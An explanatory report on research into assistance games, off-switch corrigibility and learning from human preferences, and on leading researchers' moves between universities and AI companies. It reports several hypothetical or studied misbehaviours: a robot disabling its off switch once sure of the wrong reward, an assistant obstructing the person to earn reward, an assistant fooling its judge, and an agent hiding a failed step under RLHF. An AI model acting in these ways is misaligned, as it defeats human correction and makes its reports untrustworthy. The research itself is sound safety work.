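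A robot that becomes certain of the wrong reward is a more serious problem. In the original game, the robot can learn only from the person's veto. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, investigate for itself and then decide. In the example, a robot that could find out the truth without the person would also earn 6. This is harmless if the robot's investigation is sound, but if it relies on a faulty model of humans, of the kind Dragan's group studied, it could become sure of the wrong reward with nobody able to stop it.

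They argued that designers should make the robot's uncertainty accurate, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. In their simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but eventually reduced the robot's value to the person, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found that even a moderately overconfident robot can be impossible to correct in time. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes and have already stacked two blocks. Shape A still needs one block on top and one at the side, in either order. For shape B, the next block has to go at the side. The robot starts 80% sure that the person wants A, but the person wants B and places a block at the side.

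A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone building A would make this move half the time, so it treats the move as only 2:1 evidence for B. The odds for A fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and the robot finishes shape A. Placing a block on top would only have strengthened its belief in A. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the person can stop it from finishing that shape, however rational it assumes the person is.

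In their solution, the robot assumes that people choose moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted A would put the block on top, because only A needs one there, so a block at the side suggests that the person wants B. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in games where each goal has a move that identifies it, one exchange reveals the goal, whatever the robot believed at first. This works only if the robot's list includes the right goal, because evidence cannot raise a probability from zero. People who don't think about what their moves convey could also mislead such a robot, though Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argued that it would still respond more to people than an ordinary robot would.

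*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises another objection, pointing out that an assistance game allows doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether people have one. The 2016 game does assume that people act at least roughly in line with some utility function. Later theorists have relaxed parts of this assumption. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models people with limited rationality who may be unable to compare some options, and finds that they still have no incentive to lie to the machine. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe machine has to allow for people being unable to compare some options. These models are more realistic, but they still require someone to choose a mathematical form for human values in advance.

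The main practical limit on the agenda was the amount of computation it required. The 2016 paper on the game proved that a planner can treat the two players as a single decision-maker who cannot see θ. This reduces the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden and the planner tracks probabilities over what it might be. The reduced problem is much easier than the general one in which two players each have private information. But at every step the planner still had to choose what the person would do under each possible θ. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, plans to consider at each step for the person alone.

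In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the person already knows θ. They also dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Tracking everything the robot might come to believe still took a lot of computation, and experiments before 2025 used fewer than 20 possible goals.

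### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues raised that number to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. They made a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for each mistake. The assistant has more than 20,000 possible actions, though it can use only a few at any moment.

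The team first tried PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, with a simulated person as the builder. Working alone, the simulated person completed about 71% of the house in 200 block placements and removals. A standard PPO assistant contributed nothing, because most of its early guesses about where blocks belonged were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after much tuning, it built only 7% of the house. Part of that tuning rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

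Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the winning condition, but a building assistant has to infer the blueprint and predict the person's next move. AssistanceZero trains one neural network to make four predictions from the history of play: which block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, which assistant actions look promising, and how much reward will follow. It then uses them to simulate possible futures and choose an action. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house. Together they completed 80%, and the person needed only 158 actions.

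The choice of simulated person mattered greatly, as Dragan's earlier work on human models would suggest. The team recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house on average. A simulated person trained only to earn reward had finished 99%, and one trained only to imitate the recordings had finished 41%, because its small errors accumulated. One that combined imitation with planning had finished 75% and also predicted people's actions well. Assistants trained with the reward-only simulations, which included an approximation of the noisily rational model, performed worst.

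Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants modelled on two common ways of training language models. For one, they trained a network to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, much as a coding tool completes a programmer's line. For the other, they trained that network further to imitate an expert human assistant, as in the first step of RLHF. In simulation, with the combined human model, the results were:

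| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Action prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They also tested the assistants on 16 people, who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, each person built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke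 one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The study shows that a machine can learn to play an assistance game with a huge number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence that the approach beats RLHF. The team did not run full RLHF, because judging single moves in Minecraft makes little sense. The imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded sessions of an expert to copy. The game also provides an exact blueprint for calculating the reward during training, and most things people want have no such blueprint.

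Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a way around this for chatbots. Developers would collect descriptions of tasks people might want done, have one language model play a user who wants one of them done, and have another judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would gain by asking questions and gain less by misleading the user, because the judge would check its work against the real task. For a coding assistant, the reward could come from hidden tests of the finished program. The plan depends heavily on the judge, because an assistant that can fool the judge still earns reward.

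All eight authors gave Berkeley as their affiliation, including Dragan, who had been on leave at Google DeepMind for more than a year. Grants to Dragan and to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) supported the work. Russell is still at Berkeley, and CHAI lists Justin Svegliato, another author, as a research scientist. Cassidy Laidlaw, the lead author, also has 2025 papers on reward hacking and on training models with unreliable supervision, according to ML Anthology.

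### Assistance games and language models in 2026

Several university groups have since studied when a language model should ask and when it should act. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), at the National University of Singapore and Oxford, modeled conversation as an assistance game in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant lists several guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much better it could act with that answer, and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. In the off-switch example, asking raises the expected value from 2 to 6, so the assistant should ask if the penalty is less than 4.

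On a test of household planning, this assistant met 56–59% of users' preferences without extra training. A model trained to ask clarifying questions met 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the new assistant often skipped the question and acted. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this adjustment, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users in these tests, so the results may not carry over fully to people.

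In the Stanford paper *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on vague requests such as "I need something to keep him busy", from a user who wanted a particular toy excavator. After the conversation, the models picked the right task from 15 candidates 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line coding. People in the same setting reached 48%. GPT-5.4 usually committed to an answer within about two turns. The models ran with little or no reasoning, so these figures may understate their ability.

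*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) found a similar haste in a tutoring experiment, in which people and language models watched a student work on brain teasers and decided when to step in. The models intervened at a rate of 0.94, on average about a quarter of the way through, while people intervened at a rate of 0.74, about three-quarters of the way through. The models held back much more under a different monitoring arrangement, so their tendency to intervene depends partly on how developers set them up.

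Dai and colleagues improved a small open model by training it with a reward that rose as the model ranked the user's true task higher and fell slightly with every extra turn. They did not call this an assistance game, but it has the main elements of one: a hidden goal, a simulated user who knows it, and a reward that depends on that goal rather than on approval. Ideas from assistance games could therefore spread without the name, which makes their influence on companies hard to trace. One visible sign of it is that Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan cites the 2016 model.

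### Where the four authors went

Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has remained the agenda's most prominent advocate. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that assistance games could form the core of a method for controlling AI more capable than people. He reduced the approach to three principles: a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

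The researchers around Russell at CHAI now study a wider range of subjects. The profiles of postdoctoral fellows working with him describe research on how models handle unfamiliar inputs, how planning agents might escape human control, and how AI agents can learn to ask questions when they are uncertain. The last topic is close to the original agenda, but none of the profiles mentions assistance games by name. The profiles page is only rough evidence, since parts of it are years out of date.

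Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT, where he runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. He lists three research areas on his MIT page: studying what happens inside AI models, making learning from human feedback more reliable, and working out how groups of agents and social institutions can oversee AI. The work on feedback most directly continues his doctoral research at Berkeley on the assistance game, the off-switch game and inverse reward design, which was mostly about a single robot and a single person.

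Hadfield-Menell's interest in social structures also goes back to the 2016 paper that introduced the game. That paper compared AI alignment to the economist's problem of getting an employee to act in an employer's interest, and suggested extending the model to several people with competing goals. Research on the internals of models is a larger change from that work. One of his doctoral students, Stephen Casper, works on technical AI governance, according to SCAI's *Stephen CASPER* (2025). Hadfield-Menell still trains researchers at a university, but assistance games are no longer the main focus of his group's work.

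Dragan's move to Google DeepMind took the agenda's other leading author on human models into industry, though she stayed involved in AssistanceZero.

Abbeel has been a Berkeley professor since 2008 and was a pioneer of apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from an expert's demonstrations and then performs it alone. He used it to teach helicopters aerobatic manoeuvres that only exceptional human pilots can fly. The 2016 paper treated apprenticeship learning as a special case of the assistance game, and the paperclip example comes from that analysis. Abbeel was already working at both OpenAI and Berkeley when the four authors wrote the off-switch paper, so the agenda was linked to a frontier developer from the start.

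Fortune (2025) reported that Abbeel joined Amazon in 2024 with the other co-founders of his robotics company, Covariant, in a deal that also licensed Covariant's software to Amazon. In December 2025, Amazon announced that he would lead its frontier model research team. The team builds the base model, the general-purpose network that later training turns into a product. GeekWire reported that he would also continue his existing work at Amazon.

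He appears to have kept his university post. In December 2025, Fortune described him as both an Amazon Distinguished Scientist and a Berkeley professor. CIO Dive called him an Amazon Scholar, a title Amazon gives to academics who work with it while holding a university job. CHAI still lists him as a Berkeley professor and does not mention Amazon.

Neither his title nor his team's task has much to do with assistance games. Developers normally train a base model before they use RLHF or another method of learning people's preferences. Amazon also has a pressing commercial goal, which is to catch up with its competitors. Peter DeSantis, who runs its AI organisation, said in June 2026 that its models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

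### Why the agenda stayed small

The departures came too late to be the main reason for the slow progress. Dragan and Abbeel joined their current employers around 2024, more than seven years after the first paper, and by then nobody had scaled an assistance game beyond a handful of goals. The biggest advance came after both had moved, and Dragan contributed to it. Jaime Fernández Fisac, a co-author of the 2018 paper on how much computation the games require, has also become a leader of this research and now works on it with his own group at Princeton.

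Technical difficulty better explains those early years. RLHF needs people to compare outputs, and a developer can then use standard algorithms. An assistance game needs a realistic simulation of how people respond to the machine's actions and a way to plan while the goal is uncertain. AssistanceZero needed new methods for both, and even then its creators tested it on small Minecraft houses.

Language models then widened RLHF's lead. After InstructGPT and ChatGPT, researchers who wanted to influence real assistants had good reason to study RLHF's failures instead of building an alternative. Laidlaw's other papers and the current topics of Hadfield-Menell's group fit that pattern, though they don't prove why the researchers chose those subjects. More recently, language models have made assistance games easier to build, because they can simulate the user, estimate hidden goals and evaluate the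 result. The Singapore and Oxford group used them for all three.

The moves to industry may still have hurt research on assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues kept their Minecraft world small enough for university labs to afford, and training a leading chatbot through an assistance game would take far more computing power. Dragan and Abbeel are the two original authors best placed to arrange such a test. But Dragan's published plan for Google focused mostly on other methods, and Abbeel's job is to build the base model.

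## Stanford: Dorsa Sadigh at Google DeepMind and Sanmi Koyejo at Meta

Dorsa Sadigh and Sanmi Koyejo both worked on learning from human preferences at Stanford and have since taken jobs at AI companies. Sadigh, a roboticist, works part-time at Google DeepMind and has kept her professorship and a lab of about a dozen doctoral students. Koyejo, who studies how to measure whether AI systems can be trusted, joined Meta in the summer of 2026. It is unclear how much of his Stanford job he still does.

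### Sadigh's two jobs

Sadigh finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and then moved to Stanford. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI named her a senior fellow in February 2025 (Stanford HAI, 2025), four months before her partial leave began.

Sadigh worked with Google before her leave. She co-authored a Google DeepMind paper on robot rewards in June 2023, and LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers, lists her on the March 2025 report that introduced Google's Gemini Robotics models. She therefore probably began working more hours at the company when the leave started, though Stanford gives no reason for the leave and her Stanford profiles do not mention Google. LLMpeople calls her a visiting faculty researcher, which fits someone who has kept her university post, but the directory is a weak source, compiled largely by machine and last reviewed in March 2026.

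Sadigh has given up her lecture courses, at least for a year. In each of the three academic years before the leave, she taught Stanford's course on the principles of AI in the autumn and a robotics course in the winter. For 2025–26, Stanford lists her only for independent study, in which students do their own reading or research with a professor.

Sadigh has kept her research students. In August 2026, the *People* page of her lab, Stanford ILIAD, listed 12 doctoral students and one master's student. Six of the doctoral students have a second advisor, Chelsea Finn in four cases. Three other doctoral students had finished earlier that year. In June, Stanford also listed her as program advisor to 14 master's students.

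### Choosing the most informative question

Sadigh's main contribution to reward learning was a way for a robot to choose which questions to ask. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had people compare two trajectories, which are complete movements of a car or robot through time. Each answer reveals little, so the robot has to choose its questions well to learn from only a few.

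The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory, such as speed and distance from other cars. The robot does not know the weights, w, so it assigns a probability to every possible set of them. After each answer it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, as Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains:

P(w, given the answer) ∝ P(the answer, given w) × P(w)

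In the 2017 version, weights that agree with the answer keep all their probability before rescaling. Weights that disagree shrink by a factor of exp(−d), where d is how much more reward they give to the option that the person rejected. The robot scores a possible question by how much probability the answer would remove:

score(A, B) = min(average removed if the person picks A, average removed if the person picks B)

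The robot computes both averages over its current probability distribution for w. It scores each question by the smaller average, because the answer isn't known in advance, and asks the question with the highest score.

Suppose a passenger's reward is the number of seconds saved, minus w for each metre closer the car passes to another car. The robot gives equal probability to w being 1, 2, 3 or 4. It could ask the passenger to choose between staying in lane and overtaking, where overtaking saves 5 seconds but brings the cars a metre closer. Overtaking has the higher reward for all four values of w, so the passenger's answer would rule none of them out and the question scores 0.

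If overtaking saves only 2.5 seconds, it is the better choice under the guesses of 1 and 2 but not under those of 3 and 4. Either answer removes about 29% of the probability, so this is the better question. If the passenger chooses to overtake, the probability of each of the first two guesses rises from 25% to about 35%, while the probabilities of the other two fall to about 21% and 8%.

Sadigh and colleagues had the robot construct its own questions instead of picking them from a ready-made list. Each question was a pair of continuous trajectories that obeyed the physics of the car, in scenes with other moving vehicles. Finding the best set of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot looked for the best next question each time. The team proved a limit on how many questions the method needs to converge. In simulated driving, the method reached the right reward faster than methods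 that did not choose their questions or did not construct new ones. The team then ran a user study.

Sadigh's Stanford group spent the next few years working on the method's practical weaknesses. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combined comparisons with demonstrations, because comparisons alone were a very inefficient way to learn a complicated reward. The group also found that informative questions can be hard to answer. For example, a passenger with a w of about 2.5 would struggle with the second overtaking question, and a guess would mislead the robot. The group's revised method weighed what the robot would gain from a correct answer against the person's ability to give one.

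The person also has to wait while the robot computes each question. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2024) had the robot prepare several questions at once. The ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical, so their main method favours sets of questions that differ from one another. Erdem Bıyık, Sadigh's former doctoral student, was by then a professor at the University of Southern California, so this research has a leader at a university who does not depend on Sadigh's time.

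### Did RLHF begin with robots?

Dragan said in 2023 that "Dorsa's work" of 2015 and 2016 later became known as RLHF. She is right that the two methods are similar, since both fit a reward to people's comparisons. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, notes that early papers called RLHF "reinforcement learning from human preferences".

Her dates are plausible too. The 2017 paper came out that July, but *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a follow-up from Sadigh's group, cites a 2016 workshop paper on learning from comparisons that Dragan co-wrote.

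However, other researchers had the main ideas first. Another paper from the Stanford group, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), cites 2011 work by French researchers on "preference-based policy learning." The 2018 follow-up cites APRIL, a 2012 method from the same researchers that already chose its own questions. Sadigh and colleagues said that their approach to learning from comparisons built on label ranking, an older branch of machine learning, and that the new part was asking about complex, continuous movements.

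There is little sign that Christiano and colleagues took their method from Sadigh's. They posted their paper in June 2017, a month before hers appeared, and traced their approach to the French work. Their technique was also different. Sadigh's robot learned a few weights on features that researchers had chosen by hand, whereas Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network to learn what the reward depended on, which is necessary for language models because nobody can list the features of a good answer.

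RLHF uses the same type of data as Sadigh's work but makes little use of her most distinctive idea, which is to choose the most informative questions. Christiano and colleagues tried a version of this by training several reward networks and showing people the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The InstructGPT recipe has no step for finding the most informative comparison. Uninformative questions are less of a problem for a company with 40 contractors than for a household robot with one owner.

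### From human choices to rewards written by language models

At Google, Sadigh has worked on robots that understand language. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote, describes a system in which a language model turns a person's instructions into a reward function. If someone asks a robot dog to stand on its hind legs, the model first describes the movement in words, then writes code that rewards, for example, a certain body height and tilt. A separate planner finds movements that score well. The person can watch the result and correct it in ordinary language.

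The system succeeded at 90% of 17 tasks with a simulated robot dog and a simulated robot arm, compared with 50% for a system in which the language model called on a fixed set of ready-made skills. The reward served as an intermediary because language models are poor at specifying the force on each joint but can describe what a movement should achieve.

Sadigh had tried a related idea with her doctoral student Minae Kwon and others, including a DeepMind researcher, in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023). The user described the desired behaviour or gave a few examples. A language model then assessed whether a learning agent had behaved that way, and this assessment became the agent's reward. They tested the method in simple economic games and a negotiation task.

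Both methods need far less human input than learning from a long series of comparisons, because the language model already encodes a lot about what people usually mean. In her 2023 talk, Dragan hoped for this kind of help with human models. But the language model, like a human designer, can leave something out of a reward, and the user may not notice until the robot does something unwanted. Neither paper uses the careful uncertainty tracking of Sadigh's 2017 method.

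Sadigh works on robotics at the company, not in Dragan's safety organisation. Gemini Robotics is a family of vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions and produce robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented that November's version as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Robot safety is close to Sadigh's long-standing interests, but it differs from preventing scheming or misuse in general-purpose models. She did not co-author Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which lists 30 authors.

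### Koyejo's move to Meta

Koyejo leads Stanford Trustworthy AI Research (STAIR) and co-founded Virtue AI, a company that sells security tools for AI systems. In June 2026, Meta hired him and his co-founders Bo Li and Dawn Song into Meta Superintelligence Labs, its division for advanced AI, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive there, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who runs FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab. Meta hired the three as part of an effort to secure AI agents, so it was not mainly seeking expertise in preference learning.

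Public sources do not show whether Koyejo is on leave. Zhang Yaqi's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, said that he joined Meta in July and that it was unclear whether he would keep teaching or take full leave. In late August, TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026) still called him the director of STAIR.

Koyejo's own web page, *Sanmi Koyejo*, still listed him as a Stanford professor in July and did not mention Meta. The page is weak evidence, because it gave his rank as assistant professor, while Stanford University's *Faculty by Research Focus* had listed him as an associate professor in March. He is most likely on some form of leave, because a regular job at Meta would exceed Stanford's limit on consulting and nothing suggests that he has resigned.

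Koyejo has taken leave to work in industry before. In *Sanmi Koyejo*, an interview with The Africa I Know, he said he was at Google on leave from the University of Illinois and would move to Stanford in September 2022. He did return to academia after that leave, but at Stanford instead of Illinois.

### The preference-learning course

Koyejo's move also left Stanford needing a teacher for CS329H, Machine Learning from Human Preferences, which he taught in autumn 2023 and again in 2024 with his doctoral student Sang Truong. At the start of *CS329H*, Koyejo (2023) told students it would concentrate on the statistical foundations of learning from human preferences and on how to question people in ways that improve learning. In 2025–26, Stanford University listed him as teaching CS329H in the autumn, a general machine-learning course in the winter and a course on AI measurement in the spring.

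The lecture notes grew into a textbook, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo. It begins with the noisily rational formula and its assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options. Koyejo and his coauthors warn that this assumption fails when people differ. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want long ones. Offered one of each, they split evenly. If the developer adds a second, nearly identical long answer, the short answer keeps its half of the users and the long ones get a quarter each, but the formula predicts a third for each answer.

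The book then covers how to estimate rewards and choose questions, with robot trajectories as one application. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer reveals about an unknown quantity. With b set at 1, the Fisher information about the gap between two rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the person picks the first option. An even split gives 0.25, while a question on which 99% of people agree gives about 0.01. Sadigh's robot follows a similar principle and also avoids questions with predictable answers.

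Later chapters cover assistance games, the question of whose preferences a system should serve, and Arrow's theorem. Under that theorem, no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. A company that trains one model on many people's comparisons is also combining their preferences, so it has to compromise on some of these conditions.

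The course continued after Koyejo's move. Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) lists 18 sessions for that autumn, including one each on RLHF, direct preference optimization and assistance games. Other sessions cover imperfect human reasoning and raters who favour an answer's style over its substance. A research project counts for half the grade.

Andy Haupt, Koyejo's co-author on the textbook, probably teaches the course now. He is listed first in the section for the instructor and guest lecturers, and Koyejo is not listed. The section also includes Bıyık and Cassidy Laidlaw, who led the work on AssistanceZero. Truong's Stanford University page, *Services*, lists him as a teaching fellow for the course from 2023 to 2026.

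The course survived because Koyejo had trained people who could run it and had helped write down its material. But the department may soon have to find another teacher, because neither Haupt nor Truong has a permanent faculty post at Stanford. Haupt is a postdoctoral fellow whom Koyejo co-advises, according to Foresight Institute's *Andreas Haupt*, and Truong is a student.

### What a part-time post preserves

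Part-time posts let professors train graduate students while working with a company's data and equipment. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) described them as common at the big AI labs before ChatGPT, though professors disagreed about whether they had since become rarer. Such posts can protect both graduate training and open research. Three of Sadigh's doctoral students finished in 2026, a year into her partial leave, and her lab still publishes openly. Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* lists 2026 papers on whether people enjoy exercising with a robot trainer and on agents that put the rules behind their behaviour into words. By comparison, researchers who move permanently to industry publish 65% fewer papers a year on average, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need*.

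The clearest loss so far is in teaching. Undergraduates and master's students who would have met Sadigh in class now have to seek her out for a project. Doctoral students may also get less of her attention, which wouldn't be visible in a list of advisees and papers. Half of the group have co-advisors, which reduces that risk, but the co-advisors also have their own labs to run.

A company job could also influence which problems a lab studies. Of Sadigh's 12 doctoral students, only three mention work with people in their short bios on the lab's page, and none mentions reward or preference learning. Most describe research on robot learning in general, which Google's robotics group also needs. Google is probably not the main cause of this focus, because Sadigh's students were already studying how to choose training data for large robot models before her leave, and researchers across the field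 were moving in that direction. But her part-time job gives the lab no obvious reason to return to modelling human choices, which is slower work.

Sadigh's group has always sent many of its graduates to industry. Of 13 former doctoral students and postdocs on the lab's page, three went straight to faculty jobs, two went to Google DeepMind (both in 2025 or 2026) and two, including Kwon, went to Anthropic. The other six joined robotics groups, a coding company or financial firms. An advisor inside the company can help students get jobs there, but may find it awkward to encourage research that criticises its products. There is no public evidence that Sadigh has discouraged such research.

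Independence matters more in Koyejo's case because he studies AI evaluation. He told TIME that he wants a hospital, school district or regulator to be able to find out whether an AI evaluation means anything in its own setting. Access to Meta's models and usage data would greatly improve this research. But Meta also sells the kind of system he would be measuring, and outsiders will have more reason to doubt a favourable result from a Meta employee than from a Stanford professor. Zhang noted that one of Koyejo's doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. If Koyejo keeps his Stanford lab, his students can continue to publish that kind of work, but they will need clear rules about what he may review or hold back on Meta's behalf.

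## Where Berkeley's doctoral students in the field went

When a professor takes a company job, the largest effect on the field may come years later, because fewer students learn the subject and go on to teach it. Berkeley is the best place to look for that effect because so many of the field's group leaders trained there, and because its Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) publishes a list of former members short enough to count by hand.

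### The 15 doctoral alumni

In September 2026, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) listed 15 former doctoral students. The table sorts them by the last year of doctoral study and the employer that CHAI lists for each.

| Left | University faculty | Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta | Safety nonprofit | Other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford) | | | |
| 2018 | Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) | | | |
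| 2020 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind) | | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |
| 2021 | | | Vael Gates (FAR AI) | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |
| 2022 | | Smitha Milli (Meta) | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | |
| 2023 | | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind) | Adam Gleave (FAR AI), Lawrence Chan (METR) | |
| 2024 | | Sam Toyer, Olivia Watkins (both OpenAI) | | |
| No date | | | Daniel Filan (MATS) | |
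| Total | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The three who became professors had all left Berkeley by 2020. They were among the first five to leave, out of 14 people whose departure dates are known. If departure date were unrelated to the job, this would happen only about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because the 2020 cut-off was chosen after looking at the results.

This pattern began before ChatGPT's release. Four people left in 2021 and 2022, when few outside the field had heard of RLHF, and none of them is a professor now. Three of the four, Gates, Gilbert and Milli, took postdoctoral posts before leaving university research. The share going to the big developers rose around ChatGPT's release, from two of the nine who left by 2022 to three of the five who left afterwards.

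Not everyone in the table worked on reward learning. Hendrycks studied how models handle unfamiliar inputs, Filan studied how to understand trained networks, Dennis worked on generating training environments automatically, and Kurutach worked on planning. Gilbert came from philosophy and sociology. The other ten all did some work on preferences, goals or human feedback, though where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. Three of those ten are professors, four work at the big developers and three work at nonprofits, a split much like that of the whole table.

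The table also cannot show whether Dragan's move to Google weakened students' training. CHAI gives start and end dates for 13 of the 15 students. All 13 had started by 2019, and they took about five and a half years on average. They learned the subject while she was at Berkeley full-time, and most had left before she did. At the average pace, a student who started in autumn 2023, a few months before her leave, would finish around 2029.

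### Graduates missing from the list

CHAI is slow to update its page. It still lists Sadigh as an assistant professor, although Stanford ILIAD lists her as an associate professor. It describes Chan as both an alumnus and still pursuing a doctorate. It also lists Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer as current students, but BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research lab, included them in its graduating class that June. Zhu was going to OpenAI and Lauffer to Google DeepMind.

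Russell co-advised both. Zhu studied how language models reason, while Lauffer worked on AI safety and on settings with several agents, so neither was mainly a reward-learning researcher. Micah Carroll, whom CHAI also still lists as a student, has joined OpenAI to work on safety research.

Scott Emmons has left Google DeepMind, though CHAI's entry still lists him as a research scientist there. MATS's December 2025 profile, *Scott Emmons*, describes him as independent. Emmons earned his doctorate under Russell and helped show how RLHF can lead to deception when the AI sees more than the person judging it. For instance, if the rater sees only the final result, an AI agent that hides a failed step may get a better rating than one that reports it.

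It is less clear what happened to two other students in the same line of work. Rachel Freedman studies reward models and what goes wrong when their assumptions are false. In 2024 she expected to finish in 2025, but in March 2026 her own page still described her as Russell's doctoral student. CHAI also lists Cassidy Laidlaw, who led the AssistanceZero project, as a student, six years after he started.

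The most important omissions are two professors. Andreea Bobu finished her doctorate under Dragan in 2023 with a thesis called *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*. According to Bobu, twelve university departments, including ones at Cornell, Princeton and MIT, invited her to give seminars that year. Most of these were probably job talks. She spent a year at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, a robotics research organisation, and was due to start as an assistant professor at MIT in autumn 2024. So at least some universities still wanted to hire reward-learning researchers after ChatGPT's release. Andrea Bajcsy, another of Dragan's students, finished in 2022 and is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon.

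A list of doctoral students also leaves out people who came to Berkeley as postdocs. Erdem Bıyık, Sadigh's former student, spent 2022–23 at CHAI as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan before joining the University of Southern California. Another of Dragan's former postdocs is now a professor at the University of Utah. Karthika Mohan, a CHAI postdoc who works mainly on cause and effect, took a faculty job at Oregon State University in 2021, according to CHAI.

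Adding Bobu, Bajcsy, Emmons, Zhu, Lauffer and Carroll to the 15 listed alumni makes 21 doctoral students. Five are professors, five are at nonprofits, three are elsewhere, and eight went to the three big developers and are still there as far as public listings show. The shift toward companies looks much the same in this larger group. Two of the ten who left by 2022 work at one of the three developers, compared with six of the ten who left later. These counts exclude Filan, whose entry has no date. Bobu is the only professor in the later group.

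These additions are not a random sample, since people who join famous companies are easier to trace. Some recent graduates may also return to universities, as Fisac did when he went to Princeton after working at Waymo. A company job straight after the doctorate can also be part of a university career. Bobu had already arranged her MIT post during her year at the robotics institute, and Haozhi Qi, from BAIR's class of 2026, listed both a research job at Amazon and a faculty post at the University of Chicago.

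### Dragan's students after she joined Google

Dragan kept advising at least some of her students. Jessy Lin, who started in 2020, finished her thesis, *Collaborative Language Agents*, in 2026 with Dragan and Dan Klein, a specialist in language processing, as her advisers. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026) lists 48 Berkeley theses in computing and electrical engineering, and Lin's is the only one with Dragan as an adviser. Abbeel advised two of them, both on robot learning, even though he works at Amazon. The list omits at least one thesis, Lauffer's, but nobody in BAIR's class of 37 named Dragan as an adviser either.

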